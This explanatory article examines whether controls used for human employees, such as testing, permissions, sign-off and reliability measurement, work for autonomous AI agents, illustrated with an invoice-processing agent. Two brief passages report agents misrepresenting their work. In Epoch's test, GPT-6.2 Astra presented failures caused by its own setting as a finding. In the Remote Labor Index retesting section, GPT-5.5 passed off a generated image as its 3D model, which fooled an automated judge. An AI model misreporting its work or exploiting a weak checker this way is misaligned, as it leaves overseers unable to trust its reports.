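# AI agents as a digital workforce: whether the controls that make employees dependable also work for autonomous agents

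## What it means to treat an AI agent as an employee

An AI agent is a large language model that works towards a goal in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out with software tools, takes in the result and continues. Companies now use agents for work that staff would otherwise do, such as validating payment instructions, repairing code, answering customers and processing invoices. Vendors and managers often call a group of agents a digital workforce. Some firms also give an agent a name, a login, a supervisor and a place on the organisation chart.

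The argument for treating AI agents as employees is that firms already get dependable work from fallible people through organisational controls (testing, permissions, supervision, records, accountability and liability), so the same controls should make fallible agents dependable too. How far this reasoning holds depends on how an agent works and on what a firm means by "employee", a word that covers at least four different arrangements.

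### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans, but on its own it only produces output such as text. The harness is the software that turns this output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools and services, such as a database or a store of notes that serves as memory. Together, the three parts run a loop of planning, acting and observing. The harness may also contain approval checkpoints, where the loop waits until a person agrees, and these determine how much the agent can do alone. Reid and colleagues use "plan" for output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, without implying understanding or intent.

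The following example is adapted from *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Boston University and Boston Consulting Group (BCG). An accounts-payable agent at a mid-sized firm receives an invoice for forty chairs through a shared inbox. It extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, then searches the purchasing system for the matching purchase order, the firm's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price. The order is for thirty-eight chairs, so the agent drafts a short memo to point out the difference and recommend holding the invoice. It can take some low-stakes steps without asking anyone: send the file to the person who owns the budget, request a missing document, or schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run. But it cannot release money, and a human manager must sign off before the firm pays.

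A chatbot could use the same model, but a clerk would have to paste in the invoice, read the summary, decide what to do and make any changes in the firm's systems. Telang, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members*, write that a tool that drafts text creates content risk, because the text may be wrong, while an agent also creates execution risk, because it may do the wrong thing.

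Scripted automation acts on a firm's systems, but only along a path somebody has written beforehand. The payments team at BNY, the American bank formerly called BNY Mellon, tried this with robotic process automation, in which software bots click through screens as a clerk would. According to Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a case study from May 2026, engineers had to script the bots for every screen, and maintaining them took so much effort that staff were in effect doing two jobs. *AI Agents As Employees* (Carter, Kassetty and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes an agent from a prompt chain, a fixed series of instructions to a language model that fails when something unexpected happens. An agent can choose its next step based on the last result. If an invoice has no order number, the accounts-payable agent might search by supplier, then by amount, and then write to whoever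 submitted it. Nobody has to specify that sequence in advance, so nobody has a complete list of the sequences the agent might try.

### Four meanings of "employee"

The lightest arrangement only labels the agent as an employee, with a name, an entry in the staff directory and a box on the organisation chart. On 9 July 2024 Lattice, a company that sells human-resources software, announced that it would give "digital workers" official employee records. Franklin (2024), in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way*, showed an agent called Piper on an organisation chart and promised that agents would also get goals, performance metrics, access to systems and a manager. The reaction was hostile. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan to give AI 'workers' rights*, quotes the complaint that the idea "disrespects the humanity of your real employees".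 On 12 July Lattice added a note to its announcement saying that it would not pursue digital workers in the product. Franklin, the chief executive, told HR Brew that "we need to have this conversation".

The practice continued after the product ended, and 23% of the managers whom Wiles and colleagues surveyed work at organisations that list agents on their organisation charts. IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that Bob Sternfels, head of the consulting firm McKinsey, put its staff at 60,000, counting 40,000 people and 20,000 agents, and later said the number of agents was nearer 25,000. Such totals are hard to interpret because one piece of software can run as a single copy or as hundreds. Labelling an agent an employee does not by itself change its abilities or access, but it may change how the people around it behave.

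Wiles and colleagues define an AI employee as an agent to which an organisation has assigned a standardised role, for example by granting it access to data, a defined set of tasks or some authority to act. An AI employee often uses the same technology as an agent operated by a member of staff, but differs in the authority the organisation has formally given it. BNY is the best-documented case. Bousquette (2025), in *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking*, reported that the bank had built two "personas", one to fix weaknesses in code and one to validate payment instructions, each of which could run in a few dozen copies. The bank gave its agents their own logins and confined each copy to a particular team, so that none had broad access to the company's information.

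By the time of Microsoft's case study, BNY had nearly 140 of these "digital employees", each with credentials, an avatar, an employee number and a supervisor who assigns tasks and reviews output. The first one dedicated to payments read the vendor's address on a cross-border transaction, used a mapping service to work out which "York" the address meant, checked the country code and submitted the corrected payment for a person to review. Microsoft supplies BNY with cloud computing and AI tools, and the bank's chief executive, Robin Vince, sits on the board of OpenAI, as Axios' *AI in the C-suite* (2026) notes, so neither company is a neutral source on how well the arrangement works. The description of the arrangement is more reliable, because Bousquette's earlier reporting in the *Wall Street Journal* matches it. Not every bank has copied it. Derek Waldron of JPMorgan Chase told Bousquette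 that "digital employees" was mainly a helpful model for business people, and thought agents differed enough from both staff and ordinary software that they might need their own kind of access management.

A firm can also manage an agent through a job description, targets and reviews. A senior executive at a logistics company told Wiles and colleagues about an agent called Orion, which has a job description, a clear role and performance indicators to meet, "just like anyone else". At BNY, supervisors watch a dashboard of volumes, cycle times, missed transactions and approval outcomes, and the talent department is developing a formal process for onboarding, scoring and eventually retiring agents. An episode in Microsoft's account suggests how reviewing an agent can differ from reviewing an employee. Reviewers kept sending back some of the payments agent's responses, but the team found that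 the responses were not wrong and that the reviewers were following habits from the old way of doing the work. The dashboard's approval figures had therefore reflected the reviewers' habits as well as the agent's performance.

No AI agent has the legal status of an employee. An employee is a person in law, who can hold a contract, lose a job and in some circumstances be a defendant in court. Wiles and colleagues point out that an AI system cannot face consequences or bear legal liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot on its website was effectively a separate entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and held Air Canada responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer. Responsibility has to rest with people and organisations, whether the deployer that puts the agent to work, the developer of the underlying model, or the vendor of the product.

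A firm can adopt some of these arrangements without the others. In the version by Wiles and colleagues, the accounts-payable agent has a punning name (Heath Ledger), a job title and a monthly performance review. A firm could drop all three and keep the same permissions and sign-off, or it could give a friendly name to an agent with far too much access.

### The case for

Human clerks mistype amounts and pay the same invoice twice, and a few commit fraud by inventing suppliers and paying themselves. Firms employ clerks despite these risks. They check candidates before hiring them, limit what each may approve, require a second signature on large payments, keep records, and insure against some of what still goes wrong. On this view, dependability comes from the controls around the worker. Relying on an AI agent whose reasoning is partly hidden would not be new either, since managers cannot inspect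 a clerk's mind.

Agents are in some ways easier to control than employees. A firm with a working accounts-payable agent can run a second copy at the end of the quarter without recruiting anyone. It can log every document the agent retrieves and every tool it uses, but it can't keep a similar record of a person's attention. It can also set hard limits on which of the agent's proposed actions take effect. Telang and colleagues argue that if a customer-service employee may refund at most $500 without approval, an agent doing the same job should face the same limit. They recommend that the agent only propose actions and that ordinary rule-based software check each proposal before it takes effect.

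They also advise firms to extend autonomy gradually. An agent starts by drafting material that people review, moves on to answering questions from well-governed internal sources, then proposes actions that a person confirms, and finally acts alone within narrow limits. The accounts-payable agent is at different stages for different tasks. It schedules routine invoices alone, but a payment needs a signature. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, similarly argues from a management perspective that defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation help leaders decide which work should go to machines, and that staff accept agents more readily when the agents relieve concrete frustrations. Fuller would keep humans responsible for oversight and risk throughout.

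Several advocates of treating agents as employees have a commercial interest in the idea. Telang and Hydari are academics, but their co-author Iqbal founded a company that makes an agent platform. Carter is an executive at Unstoppable Domains, whose customer-support agents appear in the paper as a success. Workday sells personnel-records software, and its *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake* urges firms to "stop installing software and start onboarding agents". Elsewhere Workday concedes that agents are not equivalent to human employees, and bases its case on the claim that both need onboarding, security and access controls. That claim is probably right, but it does not establish that the controls will work equally well on both.

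### The case against

Controls designed for employees depend partly on the fact that people can be deterred. A clerk who considers submitting a false invoice risks losing their job, their reputation and possibly their liberty. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Matthew Kropp, a senior partner at BCG and a co-author of the study by Wiles and colleagues, as saying that AI "can't be hired or fired". A manager in the study similarly said that nobody is going to withhold a bonus from the software. Firms can still prevent and detect an agent's errors, but they lose whatever control came from the worker's fear of being caught.

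People also learn from correction. A clerk who is told that one supplier quotes prices before tax will usually remember it the next day. Carter and colleagues, who favour treating agents as employees, accept that agents may not yet learn continuously as humans do, although many retain preferences and recall past interactions. Someone therefore has to add the correction through a new instruction, a stored note or further training. An agent's behaviour can also change when no one intended it to. Telang and colleagues warn that a system that passes its tests today may behave differently after a model update.

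A second clerk catches some of what the first one missed because people have different blind spots. Agents have the advantage of being easy to copy, but the copies share a model and probably their instructions, so an invoice layout that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many components fail at once for one shared reason.

An agent's speed can make periodic checks less effective. A monthly reconciliation of accounts is a tolerable safeguard against a careless clerk because the clerk can make only so many mistakes in a month. An agent that handles invoices many times faster can repeat a mistake many more times before anyone looks.

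These differences make it less certain that a control that works on people will also work on agents, but they don't show that it will fail. Deterrence was never the main defence against typing errors, a firm can use a different model for the second check, and automatic checks also run quickly. Decades of experience with a control on human staff are a reason to try it on an agent, but the deployer still has to measure whether it works there.

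*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) raises a separate objection to the label "employee" itself, arguing that it makes the people around an agent less careful. The paper relies on the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, in which managers at firms that already list agents on their organization chart caught fewer errors in a document when they believed an "AI employee" had drafted it. Across all the managers in the experiment, the label had no significant average effect. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, and Kropp does not oppose agents or even naming them. Kropp advised Rogelberg that a firm that puts AI on its chart should expect its staff to behave differently and manage the change.

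The two camps therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Telang and colleagues tell firms they will be accountable for what their agents do, and Kropp wants a particular person responsible for each process. The harder disagreement is about whether permissions, supervision and records work for agents as they do for people.

### "Safe" and "scalable"

Vendors usually imply both that a workforce of agents can be safe and that it can grow, though a firm could have either without the other. Microsoft's *AI at work* promises that leaders can add intelligence to an organisation "without increasing headcount", and Workday invites readers to imagine a firm running tens of thousands of agents under central management.

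The accounts-payable agent should count as safe only if, over a long run of the firm's own invoices, including rare and fraudulent ones, the firm wrongly pays out no more than it did with clerks, the worst single loss is one it can bear, and an identifiable person or organisation answers for the remaining errors. An average success rate can't show all of this, partly because it leaves out how serious the errors are. If an agent handles 95% of invoices correctly, its mistakes may be harmless one-day delays or ruinous payments to impostors. The firm also has to distinguish whether the agent can do the task (capability) from whether it does so consistently and under changed conditions, with predictable failures and limited harm (reliability).

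"Scalable" should mean that the amount of work can grow much faster than the human effort of checking it, without raising the harm per invoice. Manager sign-off makes this difficult because checking time grows in proportion to the number of invoices checked. Suppose 2,000 invoices arrive each day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all takes 100 hours, or more than twelve people working eight-hour days. Checking one in ten takes 10 hours, but 1,800 payments then go out with no human check. A manager could instead spend fifteen seconds on each invoice and sign all 2,000 in little more than one working day, but it is doubtful that anyone would catch many errors at that rate. The deployer can reduce human checking without adding risk only if something else catches the same errors, such as an automatic match against the purchase order or a cap on payments, or if measurements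 show that the agent seldom makes them.

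## Testing an agent before giving it a job

A firm hiring an accounts-payable clerk tests only part of the job and infers whether the clerk can do the rest. It checks a qualification, interviews the candidate, perhaps sets an exercise with a dozen invoices, and then watches the new clerk's work through a few months of probation. Someone who can match an invoice to a purchase order in the interview can almost certainly do it again on the job with another supplier's paperwork, and would probably notice an invoice that named a different company. Such inferences sometimes fail, but they work often enough to be useful because human skills tend to come together, and interviewers know from experience with other people roughly which skills accompany which.

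Agents have a less familiar mix of skills than people do. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents still fail at some tasks that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. In the projects it studied, agents were no less successful at work that takes people longer, so a time horizon (the length of human task an agent can complete) was a poor summary of their ability. An agent that reads a difficult contract correctly may misread a simple credit note, and a manager used to judging people is unlikely to expect that mistake.

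In other respects an agent is easier to test than a job applicant. A firm can have it process all of last year's invoices several times, which no applicant would agree to do, and compare the results with what the clerks did. But the firm has to hide last year's payment records during the test, or the agent may look up the answers.

### Tests on real work

The Remote Labor Index is a test that comes close to hiring an agent as a freelancer. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. Each project consists of a client's brief, the input files and the work that the freelancer delivered. The median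 project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. One brief asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and photorealistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Another asks for a sixty-second animated advertisement to fit a recorded voiceover.

The agent receives the brief and the files and works without help. For each project, three reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among the reviewers. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

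When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation. If the agent had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would still be 14.6%, according to an article in the Chinese technology press, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The Center for AI Safety has since revised the score to 15.8%. By any of these figures, the best rate rose roughly sixfold in nine months, but the best agent still failed more than four projects in five. The July results predate newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they probably understate what the best agents can do now.

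Better models caused only part of the rise. The researchers let each agent spend up to $30 per project at launch, but by July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. Agents also had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor where the project needed one, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, until it had no more objections or the money ran out. The score therefore measures the model, harness, scaffold and budget together, so a deployer that buys the same model in a cheaper product is buying a different agent from the one tested.

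Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test that was closer to a probation period. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks drawn from the work of Epoch's staff (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about the same background material as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

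Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results in October against the standard they apply to colleagues. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models may also have earned their marks on the easier criteria. For example, they suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An accounts-payable agent would make the same kind of mistake if its search of the purchasing system timed out and it told the manager that the supplier had no purchase order.

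The following month, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. A firm that compared them only on the index would have had no reason to expect so large a difference at work.

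These results are slightly less bleak than "no task" suggests. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues left chart-making out of the test, and Epoch now partly automates it. If a test drops each task once agents master it, agents will always fail the tasks that remain.

### How self-contained tasks bias the result

*Remote Labor Index*, an entry in Epoch AI's benchmark directory, describes the index's freelance projects as self-contained. The brief and files contain what the agent needs, and the project ends when the agent hands in its work. The designers left out projects that involve dealing directly with a client or whose results take a long time to judge. Epoch's own tasks were somewhat less self-contained, since the models had to gather context from a workspace, but each was still a single assignment with a clear end.

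Self-contained tests leave out a lot of what a standing job involves. An accounts-payable agent, for example, has to write to suppliers who reply late or not at all, remember that a budget owner is on leave, and notice that this month's invoice duplicates one from March. These tests are therefore likely to overstate how well an agent will perform in a standing role.

A test that marks only the answer to a client's question can pass an agent that leaves out something the client needs to know. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark that the data company Surge AI built around 50 simulated tax assignments, includes an example. A client called Anna is selling a flat she moved out of in August 2024, and asks whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. To exclude up to $250,000 of gains, she must have lived in the flat for two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly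 told her that either date would satisfy this rule, but did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale was delayed. An experienced tax adviser would have been expected to raise the deadline unasked.

Other features of these tests put agents at a disadvantage. Many of the freelance projects call for 3D models, video or sound, while much of an invoice clerk's work is with text and tables. Epoch's researchers found that models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, which is closer to matching invoices than designing a ring is. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a new employee usually gets corrections on a draft. An invoice agent could therefore do much better than 16% at its own job, but the deployer can't learn how much better from either the Remote Labor Index or Epoch's test.

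Scores on other benchmarks vary so widely that no single benchmark can represent a job. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best agent scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scores just 12% on a test that also includes finance and law, but which they designed to be hard for the strongest models. The difference mostly reflects what the designers chose to ask and how they marked the answers.

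Most jobs have no public test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks with the US government's catalogue of occupations and found that they covered 924 of 18,797 listed tasks. In office and administrative work, they covered 21 of 51 occupations, counting an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks had five or more test questions. Mercor builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps, but this gap is so large that a more generous count would probably still leave most tasks uncovered. Mercor also has an accounting benchmark, in which agents work with accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. It is the closest of these tests to the invoice job, but it doesn't include the firm's own suppliers, approval rules or badly scanned paperwork, so the deployer has to build a test that does.

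### Capability and reliability

Suppose two agents each process 80% of a firm's test invoices correctly. The steady agent gets the same 20% wrong every time, and those invoices are all in foreign currencies. The erratic agent fails on any given invoice one time in five, with no pattern. The firm can send foreign-currency invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to the steady agent. It can't divide the work this way with the erratic agent, because any invoice might be processed incorrectly.

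The two agents have the same capability as measured by average success, but the steady one is more reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, set out to measure this difference. Drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, the researchers divide reliability into four dimensions:

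- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions
- robustness, or whether it keeps working when conditions change
- predictability, or whether its confidence is a good guide to when it will fail
- safety, which here means only that the agent seldom breaks rules and does limited harm when it does.

They measured these in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GPT-4 Turbo was among the oldest, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest. The models worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench (tau-bench). GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds and change or cancel bookings in a database. Other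 researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the answer key, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero where the model allowed it. Some variation remains even at zero because of rounding in the calculations and the way busy servers group requests.

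#### Consistency

For each task, let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Outcome consistency is the average, over all tasks, of

(2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from one gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent scores 0 on a task if it succeeds half the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, because the score measures repeatability, not capability. In the example above, the steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent, with p = 0.8 on every invoice, scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Raising its success rate to 0.9 halves its failures but raises its consistency only to 0.64.

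The same p also leads to very different results depending on whether the job requires one success or success on every run. The table assumes that the runs are independent.

| Success rate on one run | Outcome consistency | At least one success in five runs | Five successes in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 99.999% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | nearly 100% | 95% |

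At least one success is a reasonable target when a person can look at five drafts and keep the best. It is also what an audience sees if the presenter of a product demonstration quietly repeats a failed attempt. A payments job is closer to the last column, because later successes don't recover the money lost to a wrong payment. If a supplier sends one similar invoice a month, an agent with a 90% success rate has a 59% chance of getting five months in a row right, and a 41% chance of making at least one wrong payment.

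Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent reaches its result the same way each time, comparing which kinds of action it takes across runs and, separately, the order in which it takes them. Agents were fairly consistent in their choice of actions but much less so in the order. An auditor might find that the accounts-payable agent checked the purchase order before drafting its memo on one invoice but after drafting it on the next, which makes it harder to tell whether the check influenced the recommendation. The cost of a task also varied considerably between runs, especially on GAIA.

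#### Robustness, predictability and safety

To test robustness, the researchers changed the conditions and divided the agent's new success rate by its original one, capping the result at 1. They made software tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed the names and formats of data, and reworded each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning. For the invoice agent, the equivalents would be a purchasing system that times out, a supplier that starts writing dates in the American order, and a manager who asks it to "hold" an invoice one day and "park" it the next.

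Predictability matters because a deployer could let an agent act alone when it is confident and send doubtful cases to a person. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. They checked calibration, which is whether tasks with 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time, and discrimination, which is whether successes tend to get higher confidence than failures. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every invoice and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person choose which invoices to check.

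The study's summary score for predictability can hide this problem. It is one minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The uninformative agent would score 0.91 out of 1. A deployer that plans to route work by confidence should look at discrimination on its own, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately.

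To measure safety, the researchers had another language model read the record of each task and look for broken rules, such as an unauthorised change or a wrong refund. They gave each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and calculated the safety score as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity. If 2% of tasks break a rule with an average severity of 0.5, the score is 0.99, but at the 2,000 invoices a day in the earlier example, that would mean 40 violations a day. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but catastrophic failures.

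### What has improved

Over the 24 months of model releases in the study, success rates rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but they don't rule out other explanations. If they are right, that would be encouraging for invoice work.

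Low consistency accounts for much of the slow progress. Outcome consistency was low in all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task and vary more between them. Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, although the latest models generally handled them somewhat better. A firm that tests only for technical faults would miss this weakness.

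Recent models were also much better calibrated, especially Claude models. The most recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. This is real progress for a firm worried about an agent that is overconfident or ignores its limits. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. The most common violation in every model was a financial error, such as a wrong charge or refund, and an accounts-payable agent would have more opportunities than most to make such errors.

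The study's limits affect how far a deployer can rely on it. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the study used only 26 tasks on τ-bench, so a single task accounts for nearly four percentage points of a success rate. Each benchmark used one scaffold, and another might produce a different pattern. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. Developers have since released stronger models, including those in Epoch's November test, so the study is better evidence about how reliability has lagged behind capability than about the reliability of any agent on sale today.

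Rabanser and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks, testing only ordinary variation and accidental faults. This matters for anyone handling payments, because people send firms fraudulent invoices, and someone who knew that an agent would read them could design one to mislead it. A good robustness score on these tests is no evidence that the agent would resist such an invoice.

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so some readers may wonder whether reliability needs its own measurements. The researchers accept this objection for perfectly accurate agents but reply that current agents are far from perfect. The table partly supports the objection, because an agent with a 99% success rate on every task already scores 0.96 for consistency. On a narrow, well-specified job, further gains in capability may solve much of the consistency problem. But a 1% failure rate on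 2,000 invoices a day still leaves 20 wrong, and the success rate doesn't show which ones.

### An entrance test for the invoice agent

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to live work, with higher minimums for more autonomous agents. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Inconsistency is mostly a nuisance when a clerk reviews everything the agent drafts, but it affects suppliers when the agent schedules payments alone.

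A firm could apply this by having experienced clerks decide the correct treatment for a set of its past invoices, then running the agent on each invoice five times. It would record the result for each invoice as well as the average, to see whether failures fall on particular suppliers or formats. It would also need to check the answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of airline tasks with the 26 sound ones, agents had higher success rates and much better calibration on the sound tasks, because faulty answers in the key had made agents that were confident and right look overconfident. The BNY reviewers who sent back correct responses out of habit would have distorted a test in the same way.

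The test must also include enough cases to detect the error rate that matters. If an agent makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen invoices, the firm can be about 95% confident that its true error rate on such invoices is below 1%, since an agent with a 1% error rate would get through all 300 without a mistake only about one time in twenty. At 2,000 invoices a day, even an error rate of one in a thousand means about two mistakes daily, and ruling out that rate with the same confidence takes about 3,000 different invoices without a mistake. Running the same 300 invoices ten times measures how consistently the agent treats them and adds little about invoices it has never seen. A random sample will contain few frauds or none, so the firm should add known frauds and report those results separately.

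After that, the agent can process live invoices alongside the clerks for a few weeks while only the clerks' decisions take effect. This is the nearest equivalent to probation. It exposes the agent to late replies, duplicates and missing documents, which a set of old files tends to leave out.

### Testing again after a model update

A clerk who has passed probation is still the same person a year later, but an agent's vendor may have moved it to a new model. Although the agent keeps its name, login and job description, for practical purposes the firm has replaced the worker. The new model has not passed the firm's test, and the old model's record is weak evidence about it.

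The new model will often be better on average, but the firm's existing checks may not catch its mistakes. Suppose the old model handled 95 of 100 test invoices correctly and its five failures were all handwritten. The firm then sent handwritten invoices to a clerk, and no errors reached the accounts. The new model handles 97 correctly, including every handwritten one, but fails on three credit notes. The clerk still checks only the handwritten invoices, so all three errors reach the accounts.

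This example is invented, but the Remote Labor Index measured a real check that worked on old models and failed on new ones. Because human reviewers are expensive, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier agents matched the human reviewers' rate of 3.3%, then used it unchanged on two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human reviewers passed 6.25% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm compare two candidates, but its pass rates for the newer models were between two and three times the human reviewers' rates.

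One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The task was to redesign a bathroom, and the agent submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D file, and the judge could not reliably operate such software. The better-looking work therefore made the faults harder for it to find. A firm that uses one AI model to mark another's invoice work should have people mark a sample again after each update, or it may mistake a weakness in the marker for an improvement in the agent. The same caution applies to the safety scores in the Princeton study, which came from a language model, though reading a record of refunds is easier than judging a 3D design.

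Changes short of a new model can also matter, such as rewriting the agent's instructions, connecting it to a different purchasing system or taking on suppliers in another country. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals even if nobody has changed the agent, because the databases, documents and tools around it keep changing. The firm could test the invoice agent on a small fixed set of cases every week and run the full test after any change to the model, instructions or tools. The weekly set should include invoices the agent used to get right, since its average score can rise even as it starts to get some of those wrong.

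A deployer can retest an agent after a model change only if it knows about the change. A firm that rents its agent from a vendor may notice a change only from the agent's work, so its contract should require the vendor to give notice of each update and let the firm keep using the old version until the new one has passed its tests.

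## How errors build up over a long task

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent of one another, and any error ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of n steps with probability

pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. To finish 100 steps 95% of the time, it would have to get 99.95% of steps right. This calculation shows how quickly small error rates add up, but it doesn't settle, as people often suggest, whether agents can do long tasks. Its assumptions are all wrong to some degree, and some make the estimated success rate too low while others make it too high.

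### One misread digit

Suppose a supplier sends a second copy of an invoice that the firm has already paid. The invoice number is 3081, but the scan is poor and the accounts-payable agent reads 3001. The agent searches the payment records for 3001, finds nothing and treats the invoice as new. The purchase order covers several deliveries and is still open, and the supplier, goods and price agree, so the agent matches the invoice to it. In its memo to the manager, the agent reports a new invoice that fits an open order. The manager compares the invoice with the order, sees no difference and signs. The firm pays twice, and its ledger now shows two deliveries where there was one. Nobody notices until the supplier's next statement arrives weeks later.

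The agent made only one mistake. Its search, match and memo would all have been correct for an invoice numbered 3001. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail, describes the same pattern, in which a wrong ID or a missing filter stays in the agent's working material and later steps reuse it as if it were right. The finished work can therefore be consistent even though it is wrong.

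### Where the formula goes wrong

The example violates the assumption that errors are independent, and so do measurements from real runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs by agents built on models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. Most of the tasks involved repairing software or operating a computer through its command line, and every step in these tasks was labeled correct or incorrect. In software repair, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%.

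When errors cluster this way, pⁿ underestimates the chance of completing a task without an error if p is the average over all steps. If 1% of steps are wrong, 100 tasks of 100 steps each contain 100 errors. If those errors fall at random, about 37 tasks have none. If they come in clusters of ten, each within a single task, they affect at most ten tasks, so at least 90 have none.

The chance of an error at a given step can also depend on the length of the whole task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The first 24 steps were identical whether the chain had 24 steps or 48. The model got all 24 right in 87% of runs of the short chain, but in 72% of runs of the long one. Most of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model also did worse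 on the same early steps when the task was longer. Larger models may be less affected, but a firm that measures an agent's error rate per line on two-line invoices should not assume the same rate on forty-page invoices.

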